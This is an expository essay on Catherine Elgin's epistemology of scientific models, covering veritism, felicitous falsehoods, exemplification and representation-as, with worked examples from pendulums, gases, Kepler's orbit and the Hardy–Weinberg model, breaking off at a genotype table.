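# Catherine Elgin on Scientific Models as "True Enough" and the Standard of Fit Between Model and Target

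## Why models known to be false are a problem for epistemology

Catherine Z. Elgin is a philosopher at Harvard University who writes on epistemology, the study of knowledge and understanding, and on the philosophy of science and art. Her best-known thesis is that scientists' models can be central to their understanding of the world even when they know the models are inaccurate, as long as the inaccuracies do not interfere with the purpose at hand. She calls such models "true enough".

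Elgin was a student of Nelson Goodman, whose *Languages of Art* (1968) treated pictures, samples and descriptions as different kinds of symbol. They later co-wrote *Reconceptions in Philosophy and Other Arts and Sciences*. She took from Goodman the idea of exemplification, the way a paint chip refers to the colour it has, which is central to her account of models. De Regt (2018), in a review of *True Enough*, also sees Goodman's legacy in how she combines epistemology, aesthetics and philosophy of science.

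Elgin developed the account over a quarter of a century. *Considered Judgment* (1996) presents a general theory of justification, in which claims become acceptable by supporting one another. The paper "True Enough" (2004) turned to scientific idealisations, and *Understanding and the Facts* (2007) rejected the assumption that everything in an understanding has to be true. The book *True Enough* (2017) has a much wider scope. In a review, Potochnik reads it as a project for epistemology as a whole, whereas the 2004 paper mainly made a case about scientific understanding. Elgin returned to models in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), and her latest book, *Epistemic Ecology* (2025), is about how people and communities correct their own methods of inquiry.

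### A clock as an ideal pendulum

A model is something that people study in order to learn about something else. Its target is the part of the world that it is a model of. Take a grandfather clock. To work out how fast it ticks, a physicist puts an imaginary pendulum in place of the real one: a single point of mass on a weightless rod, swinging without friction through a very small angle. For that imaginary object the time of one full swing, there and back, depends only on the length of the rod L and the strength of gravity g:

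T = 2π√(L/g)

For a length of 0.994 metres and g of 9.81 metres per second squared, the calculated period T is 2.00 seconds, the same as that of a grandfather clock's pendulum.

The real pendulum differs from the model on every count. Its rod has weight, its bob has a size, and the air slows it down. Deliberate misdescriptions of this sort are called idealisations, and some of them cause measurable errors. The formula leaves out the width of the swing, and a pendulum that swings three degrees to either side takes about 0.017 per cent longer than the formula gives, or about fifteen seconds a day. Someone who wants to know why a longer pendulum makes a slower clock can ignore this error, but a clockmaker has to correct it by moving the bob up a little.

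### Veritism

Epistemologists have usually tied intellectual success to truth. Alvin Goldman, whose version of this view Elgin opposes, wrote in 1999 that "people's dominant epistemic goal is to obtain true belief, plain and simple". The view is called veritism. In *Replies* (2020), a response to her critics, Elgin states it as the thesis that truth is necessary for epistemic acceptability, so that a person trying to know or understand something should not accept a claim unless it is true, whatever its other merits. In *True Enough* (2017), she also says that veritists judge methods by how well they lead to truth. Colombo, in a review of that book, warns readers not to confuse veritism with reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified when a reliable process produced it. Veritism is a thesis about what has value, and one can be a reliabilist without holding it.

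Truth, as Elgin uses the word here, does not come in degrees, so a statement that is nearly true is false. The formula for the ideal pendulum is not true of any clock, so veritism implies that a physicist who cares about knowledge should not accept it as an account of clocks. The same goes for a large part of physics, biology and economics. But people seem to understand the world best in these areas, and an epistemologist who has to call their results unacceptable has probably made a mistake somewhere. Elgin thinks the mistake is veritism. She rejects it because it cannot do justice to what scientists understand, though she does not claim to have refuted it.

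How serious the conflict is depends on the version of veritism. Nawar (2019), in *Veritism refuted?*, separates two theses that Elgin's opponents tend to hold together: that some state involving truth, such as true belief or knowledge, is the fundamental epistemic value, and that truth is the aim and norm of belief. Neither thesis obviously forbids a scientist from using a false premise to reach a true belief. This seems right, and it leaves a gap between Goldman's sentence, which states a goal, and Elgin's thesis, which sets a condition on every accepted claim. Elgin answers that such representations have much more value than their usefulness as a means. General relativity helps further research, but it also embodies a deep understanding of the physical world, and she thinks veritists miss something if they have to deny that it has this second kind of value.

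### Representations that nobody takes to be accurate

Elgin's evidence is a list of things scientists accept while knowing that they are not accurate. Veritists can explain honest error, such as the old theory that heat is a fluid, by saying that people believed something false and later found out. They can't explain the model of a pendulum with a weightless rod this way, because the scientists who use it already know that real rods have weight.

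The simplest example is the smoothed curve. Suppose a student hangs 100, 200 and 300 grams from a spring and measures stretches of 2.1, 3.9 and 6.1 centimetres. She draws a straight line at two centimetres per hundred grams and reasons with it from then on, even though it misses all three points. If she could accept only what she was convinced was true, she could keep neither the line nor the readings, which she suspects contain small errors.

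Some laws hold only under special conditions. Snell's law relates the angle at which light strikes a surface to the angle at which it continues on the other side. For example, light that enters water from air at 45 degrees to the perpendicular bends to about 32 degrees. The law is accurate only for isotropic media, materials whose optical properties are the same in every direction, and most media are not isotropic. A calcite crystal splits a beam in two, and one of the two beams generally does not follow the law. Elgin resists making the law accurate by writing the restriction into it. She thinks a law expressly limited to isotropic media would wrongly suggest that it offers no insight into other materials.

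Economists use stylised facts, broad regularities that do not match the detailed figures exactly, as starting points for theory. Nicholas Kaldor, who popularised the term, included among them the claim that wages take a steady share of national income over the long run. The measured share varies from year to year and between countries.

The discussion centres on idealised models, and Elgin returns most often to the ideal gas. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a quantity n of gas, where R is a constant. She reads it as a description of a gas whose molecules take up no space and do not attract one another. No such gas exists, and if current physics is even roughly right, none could, but chemists and engineers use the law all the time.

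Elgin's examples also include thought experiments. Albert Einstein imagined a person in a closed lift far from any star. If the lift accelerates upwards at 9.8 metres per second squared, she feels the floor press on her feet and sees a dropped ball fall exactly as she would on Earth. Nobody has ridden in that lift, but physicists still learned something about gravity from it. Elgin also draws examples from outside the natural sciences. The political philosopher John Rawls asked what principles of justice people would choose if they took no interest in one another's fortunes and did not know their own place in society, although no actual citizens are like that.

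Some of the representations Elgin has in mind, such as diagrams and ball-and-stick models of molecules, are not statements, so they cannot be false in the way a sentence can. She admits that "falsehood" is a bit of a misnomer for them, but uses it because someone who took a ball-and-stick model for a realistic likeness would go wrong much as they would by believing a false description.

### Why the falsehoods are not just temporary

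Elgin finds nothing in the history of science to support the veritist's possible reply that idealisations such as ideal gases and weightless rods are temporary, and that a finished science will replace them with true descriptions. Chemists have improved on the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between molecules, by developing the van der Waals and virial equations, which take account of them. But these equations are also idealisations, and no real gas obeys them exactly. Scientists expect to keep using models, though better ones than they have now.

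Frigg and Nguyen defend veritism, but in *Mirrors Without Warnings* they agree with Elgin in rejecting the scaffolding answer, which they call "eschatological". The ideal gas law is central to thermodynamics, and current theories contain as much idealisation as the theories they replaced. Even if a perfect future science contained no falsehoods, epistemologists would still have to explain what is good about present-day science, which already succeeds.

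Elgin also uses an argument from the philosopher Paul Teller. Textbooks give the speed of sound in dry air at 20 degrees Celsius as about 343 metres per second. The speed depends on the state of the air, which varies from place to place in any real room. If the air is one degree warmer at the ceiling than at the floor, sound travels about 0.6 metres per second faster there. So the room has no single exact speed of sound that a better instrument could find. A physicist has to treat the air as uniform, though it isn't, to give one figure. According to Elgin, Teller concludes that science consists of idealisations through and through.

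The example is good, but it does not support so broad a conclusion. "Sound travels at between 342 and 345 metres per second everywhere in this room" may well be literally true, so a veritist can accept it. Nawar similarly objects that Elgin has not shown that her falsehoods cannot be eliminated. Elgin grants this and replies more modestly that nobody at present knows how to do without these falsehoods, and that scientists show no inclination to try. Her reply is enough to refute the scaffolding answer as a description of science, though it does not prove that no truth could ever do the same job.

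### Why "approximation" does not settle the matter

The other response is to say that models are approximately true and that approximate truth is good enough. Elgin allows that this is often plausible, but she objects in the 2022 paper that the word "approximate" covers at least four different situations.

- An approximation can be slightly off everywhere. Anyone who uses 9.8 metres per second squared for gravity at the Earth's surface is wrong almost everywhere, but never by more than about a third of one per cent.
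- It can be accurate nearly everywhere, with a few bad exceptions. Most solid elements need about 25 joules to warm one mole (a standard count of atoms) by one degree at room temperature. Diamond needs about 6.
- It can be accurate only in the cases that scientists care about most, even if those are a minority. Elgin's example is Snell's law.
- It can be accurate for a group and for none of its members. Economists model car buyers as perfectly rational, and no buyer comes close. If half of them pay a thousand dollars too much and the other half a thousand too little, the average is exactly right and every individual prediction is wrong.

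These kinds of approximation have little more in common than a family resemblance. Calling a model a good approximation therefore doesn't specify what it is close to, in which cases, or why that kind of closeness matters. These questions matter in the example of the car buyers, where Elgin writes that individual departures from rationality cancel out in the aggregate. Whether they do is a question of fact, and if most buyers err in the same direction, the average is wrong too.

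Elgin argues that some models are not approximations in any of these senses. Biologists use the Hardy–Weinberg model to work out how the variants of a gene, called alleles, would be distributed in the next generation if evolution were not acting on them. They assume an infinite population that mates at random. "Populations are not nearly infinite," Elgin writes in the 2017 book, and she adds that she is unsure what it would mean to say that they were. A veritist might answer that a wildly false assumption can still give a nearly correct result. In a population of ten million, chance typically shifts the frequency of an allele that makes up half the gene pool by only about a hundredth of a percentage point per generation. This answer works for chance, but real populations also undergo selection, mutation and migration, and when those are strong, the model's figures may be far from the real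 ones. Biologists still use the model in such cases, to see what the population would have looked like without those processes.

Nawar suggests, on the veritist's behalf, putting the hedge into the sentence, so that the scientist accepts only "approximately, PV = nRT" or "as an idealisation, PV = nRT". Elgin agrees that such sentences may deserve belief, but she doubts that they can replace the original in reasoning. An engineer who knows the volume, temperature and amount of gas in a tank can calculate a pressure from the plain law. But "as an idealisation, PV = nRT" and the same data imply nothing about the pressure in the tank. The version with "approximately" does better, and Elgin concedes that it is sometimes adequate.

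### The concepts Elgin puts in place of truth and belief

Elgin calls the items on her list felicitous falsehoods. In *True Enough* she defines a felicitous falsehood as "an inaccurate representation whose inaccuracy does not undermine its epistemic function". In the 2022 paper she makes the stronger claim that the inaccuracies are fruitful, and that models give access to hidden aspects of their targets because of them. The weightless rod of the ideal pendulum easily meets the book's definition, since it does no harm, but it takes a further argument to show that it helps in the way the 2022 paper describes.

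If scientists do not and should not believe these representations, they must take some other attitude toward them. Elgin, drawing on the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, calls it acceptance. To believe a claim is to take it to be true, whereas to accept it is to be prepared to reason and act on it, and to know how, when trying to find out or understand something. Acceptance also includes limits on how the claim is used. For example, physicists model the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid for some purposes and as a rigid shell for others. Believing both descriptions literally would mean believing a contradiction, but physicists can safely accept both because they restrict the inferences in which they use each one.

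The phrase about cognitive ends rules out policies that serve other purposes. A juror may be convinced, with good reason, that the defendant is guilty and still vote to acquit because the court excluded the decisive evidence. The juror is following a policy about which premises to use, but Elgin does not treat it as a guide to what people should accept when they only want to find out what happened. Courts' rules of evidence reflect a preference for letting the guilty go over convicting the innocent.

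Profession is to acceptance as assertion is to belief. Asserting a claim puts it forward as true, while professing it makes it available to others as a premise or rule of inference, in a given context and for a given cognitive purpose. A teacher who writes PV = nRT on the board at the start of a lesson on gases is professing the law. She would be lying if she asserted that the air in the room satisfies it exactly.

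The last replacement is understanding for knowledge. A person can know single facts, for example that a certain clock runs slow in summer. Understanding, in Elgin's sense, is of a topic. It consists in commitment to a comprehensive and connected body of information that is grounded in fact and responsive to evidence, and that a person can use to draw conclusions that are not trivial. Someone who understands pendulum clocks can work out that ten degrees of warming lengthens a steel rod by about 0.012 per cent and costs the clock roughly five seconds a day, and can say what a rod of another metal would do. The parts of such a body of information stand or fall together. In a post on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, Elgin says that a person does not accept the kinetic theory of gases because she has already accepted each of its claims one by one. She accepts the claims because they belong to a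 theory that is acceptable on the whole. (The test for the whole is what Elgin calls reflective equilibrium, a state in which the commitments support one another and are at least as reasonable as any available alternative.)

To understand something, a person must also accept the account of it herself. The philosopher Emma Gordon put to Elgin the case of Stella, a creationist who teaches the theory of evolution competently but accepts none of it. Elgin holds that Stella understands the theory, as a literary scholar understands *Paradise Lost*, but does not understand how the diversity of life on Earth came about. This seems right, and it shows that Elgin uses "acceptance" in a strong sense.

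The phrase "grounded in fact" is less clear. Elgin says that understanding must somehow answer to the facts, but also that a representation, true or false, is acceptable because of its place in a body of commitments in equilibrium. For this reason De Regt, who is sympathetic to the project, finds her position on truth "somewhat vague and ambiguous."

All of this applies only to effective models, by which Elgin means models that serve their epistemic purpose. A model on which heavier bobs swing faster is inaccurate, as the ideal pendulum is, but its inaccuracy is not felicitous. For Elgin, a model is adequate if the inferences people draw with it are informative about the target and not misleading, so "felicitous" is more than a compliment for falsehoods that scientists happen to like. Anyone with a stopwatch and two bobs of different weight can check whether the heavier one swings faster.

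## How a model shows features of its target

"Telling Instances" uses Goodman's theory of symbols to explain how people can learn about a real clock by studying an ideal pendulum. On Elgin's account, a model stands for its target and serves as a sample of some of its own features, and the people who use it ascribe those features, or related ones, to the target. She rejects the natural answer that people learn about the clock because the model resembles it. The paper opens Frigg and Hunter's collection *Beyond Mimesis and Convention* (2010) and also exists in Spanish as Elgin's *Ejemplos elocuentes* (2012).

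### Pictures of griffins

Denotation is the relation between a name and its bearer. Philosophers usually reserve the word for language, but Elgin and Goodman extend it to pictures, maps, equations and models. A portrait denotes its sitter, and a model of the hydrogen atom denotes every hydrogen atom. Parts of a representation can also denote. In a double portrait of the Duke and Duchess of Wellington, one patch of canvas denotes the Duke. A speaker can create this relation just by declaring it. To explain the layout of the Harvard campus indoors, Elgin points at the furniture and says that this chair is Widener Library and this table is University Hall. The chair then denotes the library, although we can't learn from it what the library is like.

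Pictures of griffins are harder to account for, because there are no griffins to denote. Elgin separates two meanings of "picture of". A representation of a griffin would have to denote a griffin, which no picture does, whereas a griffin-representation only has to belong to a certain genre. People learn to recognise that genre as they learn to recognise landscape paintings, without visiting the places painted. Frigg and Nguyen (2017), in *Scientific Representation Is Representation-As*, explain that Goodman treated "unicorn-picture" as a single indivisible term, like "table". Calling something a unicorn-picture therefore doesn't imply that unicorns exist.

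Likewise, there are no ideal gases to represent, but physicists have many ideal-gas-representations. Elgin does not count this as a defect. She contrasts it with caloric, the fluid that chemists once took heat to be. A graph of the proportion of caloric in different substances was meant to denote something real and failed, whereas nobody who writes down the ideal gas law is trying to denote an ideal gas. A physicist can use an ideal-gas-representation to denote something that does exist, such as the helium in a balloon.

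### What a paint chip is a sample of

Denotation determines what a model is about. Elgin uses samples to explain how a model can also be informative. One of her examples is a blue chip on a paint manufacturer's card. The chip is half an inch long, rectangular, third from the left in the top row, and made in Baltimore on a Tuesday. Customers treat it as a sample of the colour and ignore its other features. Elgin calls the relation between the chip and its colour exemplification. An object exemplifies a feature when it has the feature and refers to it by having it.

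To exemplify a feature, a sample must both have the feature and refer to it. A red chip cannot exemplify blue, whatever the manufacturer declares, so people cannot make something exemplify a feature just by saying so, as they can with denotation. And if having a feature were enough, a chip made on a Tuesday would be a sample of things made on Tuesdays. A sample can also refer more or less precisely, so a patch of dark pink can exemplify that exact shade or just pink. In Elgin's *Making Manifest* (2011), a swatch of herringbone tweed usually exemplifies its pattern, but in another setting it might exemplify being a good potholder. People need background knowledge to interpret a sample, and the feature that matters may not be the most obvious one. The most obvious feature of a manufacturing process may be its noise, but in a safety inspection the process may exemplify a barely detectable vulnerability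 to sabotage.

A sample must also put people in a position to recognise the feature, which Elgin calls epistemic access. A torch beam travels at the speed of light, but nobody finds out the speed by looking at the beam, so the beam does not exemplify it. The roof of a crocodile's mouth is a distinctive yellowish pink, but looking at it is dangerous, so a paint company prints the colour on a card instead. The chips on such cards usually contain ink or dye and no paint, so it is a fiction that they are samples of paint. Elgin thinks the fiction is harmless, because the chip has the same colour as the paint and people use it only to show colour.

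Scientists make samples for the same reason. They test distilled water to find out how well water conducts electricity, because a current in a lake or a bath might be due to dissolved impurities. Distilled water does not occur in nature, but it exemplifies a property of natural water that the impurities obscure. A doctor who reads an electrocardiogram, a trace of the heart's electrical activity, attends to the shape and spacing of the waves. On paper that moves at 25 millimetres per second, peaks 20 millimetres apart mean 75 beats per minute. Elgin points out in *Exemplification* that the colour and thickness of the line are irrelevant, and that cardiologists agree on this in advance.

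People can also learn something new from a sample. A mining inspector who collects air from a shaft does not know which gases it contains until he has analysed it. He then has to judge whether the air is typical of the whole mine or only of that depth, relying on assumptions about how he took the sample. Someone using a model likewise has to find out what it exemplifies and then, as a separate step, decide how far the result applies to anything else.

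### Mrs Siddons as the Tragic Muse

Elgin combines denotation and exemplification to explain how one thing can represent another as something, as when caricaturists drew Winston Churchill as a bulldog. Joshua Reynolds's 1784 painting portrays the actress Sarah Siddons as the muse of tragedy. The title alone establishes that the painting denotes Siddons. It is also a muse-picture, though there are no muses, and as such it exemplifies nobility, seriousness and perhaps a sombre theatricality. Viewers are invited to find these qualities in her.

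In general, x represents y as z when x is a z-representation that, as such, denotes y. The words "as such" exclude accidental pairings. Merely stipulating that a picture of a tree denotes the philosophy department doesn't represent the department as a tree. For that, the picture has to bring out features of trees that people can look for in the department, such as common roots, branches that flourish while others wither, and possibly some dead wood. In Elgin's words, x "exemplifies certain properties and imputes those properties or related ones" to y.

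Elgin takes from the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes the idea that scientific models work in this way. A physicist who treats a spring as a harmonic oscillator, an idealised system in which the restoring force is exactly proportional to the displacement, uses an oscillator-representation to denote the spring. In the model, a stretch of two centimetres takes twice the force of a stretch of one, and the physicist expects the real spring to behave likewise.

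Imputation is the step of ascribing the features to the target. In Elgin's formula the symbol does the imputing, but Frigg and Nguyen assign it to the person who uses the symbol. Their version is clearer, since a drawing of a boxer ascribes nothing to Margaret Thatcher until somebody uses it to say that she is relentless. Whether she was relentless is a separate question, because a model can represent its target and be wrong about it. Nguyen and Frigg illustrate this in *Scientific Representation* (2022) with a stunt planner who wants a car to jump across London's Tower Bridge while the bridge is half open. The planner models the car as a sphere and calculates the minimum speed from the bridge's length and the angle of its two leaves. For an opening span of 61 metres and leaves at 20 degrees, the formula gives about 27 kilometres per hour. If the real leaves stand at 40 degrees, it gives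 about 43, so a driver who trusts the first figure will not make it across.

### Why resemblance cannot do this work

The obvious rival to this account is the view that a model represents whatever it resembles. Frigg and Hunter describe the debate as stuck between this view and its opposite, that representation is arbitrary stipulation. Elgin accepts that stipulation can establish what a model denotes, but thinks neither view explains how a model can be informative.

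Elgin's first objection, a logical one, is that resemblance does not make one thing a representation of another. If a photograph resembles a woman, she also resembles the photograph, but she doesn't represent it. Although everything resembles itself perfectly, hardly anything represents itself. Two prints of the photograph resemble each other far more than either resembles the woman, yet neither print is a picture of the other.

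A defender of the resemblance view could reply that stipulation determines which thing represents the other, and resemblance determines what the other is represented as. But any two things are alike in some way, so any tree-picture that someone used to denote the philosophy department would represent it as a tree. The defender will want to restrict the claim to relevant likenesses, as the philosopher Ronald Giere does when he says that a model is similar to its target in certain respects. Elgin agrees that a model that exemplifies a feature of its target resembles the target in that respect. But she argues that even a relevant likeness is not sufficient, citing the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

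The space shuttle Challenger was destroyed on 28 January 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in cold weather. The day before, engineers involved in the shuttle's design had warned NASA of this danger and faxed supporting data, including the launch temperatures of earlier flights and six kinds of damage to the rings. A plot of damage against temperature would have made the danger clear, but other information in the fax obscured the pattern. In Elgin's terms, the data had the correlation but did not exemplify it. The case is not a clean test of this idea, since NASA launched despite the engineers' explicit warning, but it illustrates how data can resemble their target in the right respect without anyone learning from the resemblance.

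### "Those properties or related ones"

Elgin calls the words "or related ones" crucial. Her example is a caricature that exaggerates the size of a man's nose. The drawing directs attention to the nose, and a viewer who understands caricature may conclude that it dominates the man's face, or that nosiness dominates his character. Such a viewer does not conclude that the man's nose is actually enormous.

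The first conclusion is still about noses but scales the exaggeration down. In *Caricatures and Prop Oriented Make-Believe*, Caldarola and Plebani describe a case of this kind, in which an artist gives a person enormous ears to point out that the person has rather big ones. The second conclusion moves from a feature of the face to a feature of the personality. So the feature that a model exemplifies can differ from the feature that people ascribe to the target, and Elgin's concession to resemblance holds only when the two are the same.

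The clause is necessary because scientists rarely ascribe a model's features to its target unchanged. On a map at a scale of 1 to 20,000,000, Paris and New York are 29 centimetres apart, and the reader takes the cities to be 5,800 kilometres apart. Frigg and Nguyen accept the clause but object that it is too vague, since any property is related to any other in some way. They also point out that the relation need not be idealisation, since 29 centimetres is not an idealised version of 5,800 kilometres. They want every model to come with an explicit rule of translation, which they call a key. Elgin leaves the translation to context. Context is usually enough for a newspaper cartoon, but the example of the nose shows that it can leave two readings open, and an engineer who scales up results from a model ship needs a single reading.

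### Hughes's three steps and the giraffe

Scientists work with models rather than just looking at them as people look at paintings, and Elgin uses Hughes's *Models and Representation* (1997) to explain this. Hughes divides modelling in physics into denotation, demonstration and interpretation. Elements of the model denote elements of the physical world. Physicists use the model's "internal dynamic" to demonstrate conclusions, which they then interpret to make predictions about the world.

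His example is a figure Galileo drew to compare a body that speeds up steadily from rest with one that moves throughout at half the first body's final speed. One line denotes the time, and lines at right angles to it denote the speeds at successive moments. The lines for the first body grow from zero and fill a triangle, and those for the second fill a rectangle half as wide. The demonstration is the geometric proof that the triangle and the rectangle have the same area. On the modern reading, area stands for distance, so the interpretation is that the two bodies travel equally far. For example, a stone that falls for three seconds reaches 29.4 metres per second and covers 44.1 metres, the same distance as a body that moves at a steady 14.7 metres per second for three seconds.

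Elgin finds this scheme "suggestive, but schematic" and fills it in. For her, a model's internal dynamic is a set of permissions and prohibitions for reasoning with it. It covers background assumptions, ways of classifying things, forms of inference and standards of relevance and precision. The permitted reasoning may include analogy and need not be done on paper. In the late 1940s the economists Bill Phillips and Walter Newlyn built a machine that represents money moving through an economy as water flowing through tanks and pipes. Its users reason by changing a flow and watching the water levels. The internal dynamic also determines when to stop reasoning. If the gauge on a tank can be read only to the nearest kilopascal, calculating the pressure to six figures is pointless.

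Some prohibitions apply to valid inferences. Elgin says it follows from pV = nRT that the item in question is not a giraffe and that the gas model is applicable in New York. These conclusions are true but useless. Every statement has endlessly many such consequences, and a physicist who gave them all equal attention would never calculate the pressure.

Elgin uses exemplification to explain why idle inferences are blocked. The ideal gas law exemplifies how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another, and the internal dynamic licenses inferences that bring out this dependence. But she also says that the model comes to exemplify the dependence through these inferences, so the explanation is circular unless it includes the user's question, which in her account guides the choice of constraints. Someone who asks what happens when a closed ten-litre tank with 0.4 moles of gas warms from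 300 to 330 kelvin has reason to calculate that the pressure rises from about 99.8 to about 109.7 kilopascals, and no reason to draw irrelevant inferences, such as ones about giraffes. This makes the dynamic less internal than its name suggests, because the same equation would license different inferences for a user with a different question.

The last step is interpretation, which Elgin says is not literal. Gas molecules are not spheres; a nitrogen molecule, for example, is about a third longer than it is wide. A physicist who imputes the spherical shape to it is in effect treating it as a sphere with distortions and ignoring the distortions as irrelevant to the question. In the same way, the physicist treats a real spring as a harmonic oscillator with friction added.

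### Kepler's ellipse

According to Kepler's first law, the Earth moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, a point on the long axis away from the centre. Textbook diagrams show an ellipse much longer than it is wide. The real orbit has an eccentricity of 0.0167. Eccentricity measures how far the focus is from the centre as a fraction of half the long axis, so a circle has an eccentricity of zero. The ratio of the short axis to the long axis follows from it:

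b/a = √(1 − e²) = √(1 − 0.0167²) ≈ 0.99986

The short axis is therefore only about 0.014 per cent shorter than the long one. In a drawing with a long axis of 20 centimetres, the difference would be 0.03 millimetres, much less than the width of a pencil line, and the sun would be 1.7 millimetres from the centre. Readers would see a circle with the sun slightly off centre. An accurate drawing would be an ellipse, but it could not exemplify that property, because nobody could see it.

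The exaggerated diagram exemplifies being an ellipse, and Elgin calls such models correct when they are interpreted this way. The orbit really is an ellipse, and the exaggeration only makes its shape visible. Unlike the caricature, the diagram does not need the clause about related properties, because the drawn curve and the orbit share the same feature.

The diagram misleads anyone who thinks the orbit has the drawn proportions. If the orbit's short axis were 60 per cent of its long axis, its eccentricity would be 0.8, and the Earth would be nine times as far from the sun at one end as at the other. The true difference is about 3.4 per cent. A pupil who reads the diagram this way may well conclude that summer comes when the Earth is near the sun, although the Earth is closest in early January, in the northern winter. Elgin holds that models are symbols and that people can misread them like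 any others. This is reasonable, but it means that the diagram is accurate only together with a convention that pupils have to learn.

### Maxwell's idle wheels

Other models contain things that have no counterpart in the target. In 1861 James Clerk Maxwell pictured the magnetic field as tiny vortices spinning around the lines of magnetic force. Neighbouring vortices that spin in the same direction would rub against each other, because their surfaces move in opposite directions where they meet. Engineers put an idle wheel between two gears that need to turn the same way, and Maxwell likewise put layers of small round particles between the vortices. Where neighbouring vortices spin at the same speed, the particles turn in place. Where the speeds differ, the particles are carried along, and Maxwell took their movement to be an electric current. He also made the vortices elastic and calculated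 that waves would travel through them at about 310,700 kilometres per second, within about 1.3 per cent of Armand Fizeau's measurement of the speed of light.

Elgin reads the wheels as fictional devices that bring out a structure. Forces in the electromagnetic medium are related to one another in the same way as forces in the mechanical one, so physicists could apply what they knew about mechanics to electricity and magnetism. Ascribing the wheels themselves to the field would be a mistake, and Maxwell wrote that he did not put them forward as a connection existing in nature. The model exemplifies an abstract pattern that both systems share and that is neither mechanical nor electromagnetic.

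Frigg and Nguyen instead treat Maxwell's model as a model of the ether, the mechanical medium that physicists once believed filled space. They list it among models that people thought denoted something real but that did not. If the target is the electromagnetic field, the model denotes something that exists, and the structure Maxwell found in it has lasted, but if the target is the ether, the model denotes nothing, like the caloric graphs. Physicists of the 1860s did not separate the two targets, so Elgin's favourable verdict depends partly on a choice that later physicists made. Her account allows this, because people fix what a symbol denotes by how they use it, but it means that a model can become felicitous after it is made.

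### How an equation can have a temperature

The paint chip can be a sample of blue because it is blue. A set of equations can't be hot or cold, and an imaginary gas has no measurable temperature. If exemplification requires having the feature, it seems that neither can exemplify a temperature, and the account fails for the theoretical models it was meant to explain. The philosopher Martin Thomson-Jones uses the ideal pendulum to argue more generally that nothing outside space and time can have a length or swing.

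Elgin grants that, strictly speaking, an abstract model of a pendulum does not exemplify the pendulum's mass. It exemplifies a mathematical property, the magnitude of that mass, which physical objects can also have. It does no harm to say that models exemplify physical magnitudes, as long as everyone knows that this is loose talk. In the example of the warming tank, the equation makes pressure proportional to temperature at constant volume, so when one rises by a tenth, the other does too. The equation has this pattern without having a temperature, and helium in a real tank very nearly has the same pattern.

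This explains what an equation and a gas can have in common, but not why the equation is about gases. The price of a bag of apples is also directly proportional to its weight, and the bare mathematics exemplifies that just as well. Elgin can answer that the letters denote features of the gas in the tank, with T standing for its temperature. That works when there is a target, but biologists also study models of populations with more than two sexes, including numbers of sexes that no known population has. The letters in these models denote nothing real, yet the models are plainly about sexes.

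Frigg and Nguyen address such cases by distinguishing the object that serves as a model from the interpretation people give it. The Phillips–Newlyn machine contains water and no money. Under an economic interpretation, though, a fixed number of litres always counts as a fixed number of millions in the model's currency, so under that interpretation the machine has money in it. Frigg and Nguyen hold that having a feature in this sense is enough for exemplifying it. *Smugglers of reference*, a paper on scientific representation, applies the same idea to equations. The uninterpreted mathematics of a predator–prey model is only a "carrier", and an interpretation gives each mark its meaning, so that m becomes the rate at which predators die naturally. To represent actual animals, the model must also denote them.

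They also suggest a second explanation, based on fiction. Hobbits are small in Tolkien's novels, so a reader who calls them giants is mistaken, even though hobbits don't exist. Similarly, the ideal gas has a temperature of 300 kelvin in the fiction that physicists ask one another to imagine.

Either repair loosens the requirement that made samples trustworthy. A customer can rely on the paint chip because it really has the colour. If an interpretation is enough, it seems that somebody could declare that the salt in a saltshaker is the water in San Francisco Bay and claim that the shaker exemplifies the tides. Frigg and Nguyen reject the saltshaker as a model of the bay because it typically has no properties that correspond to those of the bay. They are right, but their reason depends on what the shaker is literally like. The Phillips–Newlyn machine is useful because water that leaves one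 tank really does arrive in another, as money that one person spends is money that another receives. The interpretation is needed to make this pattern about money, but the pattern is a literal property of the water's flow.

Elgin therefore doesn't need the repair to explain how an equation can share something with a gas, since the mathematical properties in her account already explain that. She does need something like it to say what a model without a target is about, or to say in plain words that an imaginary gas is at 300 kelvin. Her account already has most of what this requires. She holds that samples require interpretation, and she allows metaphorical exemplification. In *Making Manifest*, an active toddler can exemplify being a tornado, and Tchaikovsky's Sixth Symphony can exemplify a certain kind of hopelessness. Frigg and Nguyen prefer their own term because scientific interpretations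 follow strict rules, but they say the choice of term makes no substantive difference.

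## Why omission and distortion can help understanding

In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, Elgin argues that scientists often ought to leave details out of their models or get them wrong, because a complete and accurate account would hide the patterns they are trying to understand. Most defenders of idealisation argue only that scientists may do so when the details don't matter. Elgin writes that "too much information is an impediment to understanding." Similarly, a paint chip shows a colour more clearly than a painted house does, because the house also has windows, shadows and dirt.

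Elgin separates omission from distortion. Every representation omits something, so a model that only left things out would not count as a falsehood, even in her broad sense. A distortion attributes to the target a feature it lacks. Since Elgin calls models felicitous falsehoods, she needs both omission and distortion to be useful. Three of her cases, from genetics, fluid mechanics and ecology, are the best tests of that claim.

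### The Hardy–Weinberg model

Suppose a gene has two alleles, A and a, and each individual carries two copies of the gene, one from each parent. The possible genotypes are then AA, Aa and aa. Geneticists call individuals with one copy of each allele heterozygotes. In 1908 Godfrey Hardy and Wilhelm Weinberg independently worked out what happens to the genotype frequencies when only reproduction affects them. Their model assumes an infinite population that mates at random, with generations that do not overlap, and with no mutation, migration or selection.

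Let p be the share of A among all the copies of the gene, and q = 1 − p the share of a. Under random mating, a child's two copies are like two random draws from the parents' gene pool. The chance of drawing A twice is p × p. The chance of drawing one of each is 2pq, because the A can come from either parent. The children's genotypes therefore occur in these proportions:

AA: p²  Aa: 2pq  aa: q²

The share of A among the children is p² plus half of 2pq, which is p(p + q), or p. The allele shares therefore stay the same, and the genotypes reach the proportions above after one generation and stay there.

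Collin Rice explains in *Understanding Realism* (2021) that early Darwinians who believed children blend their parents' traits faced a problem. Natural selection needs variation, but blending would reduce it in every generation, halving the variance each time under random mating. Hardy and Weinberg showed how variation can persist if parents pass on their genes unblended.

Suppose a biologist samples 1,000 animals and finds 400 AA, 400 Aa and 200 aa. Together they carry 2,000 copies of the gene, of which 1,200 are A, so p is 0.6 and q is 0.4.

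| Genotype | Animals found | Hardy–Weinberg figure |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 400 | 360 |
| Aa | 400 | 480 |
| aa | 200 | 160 |

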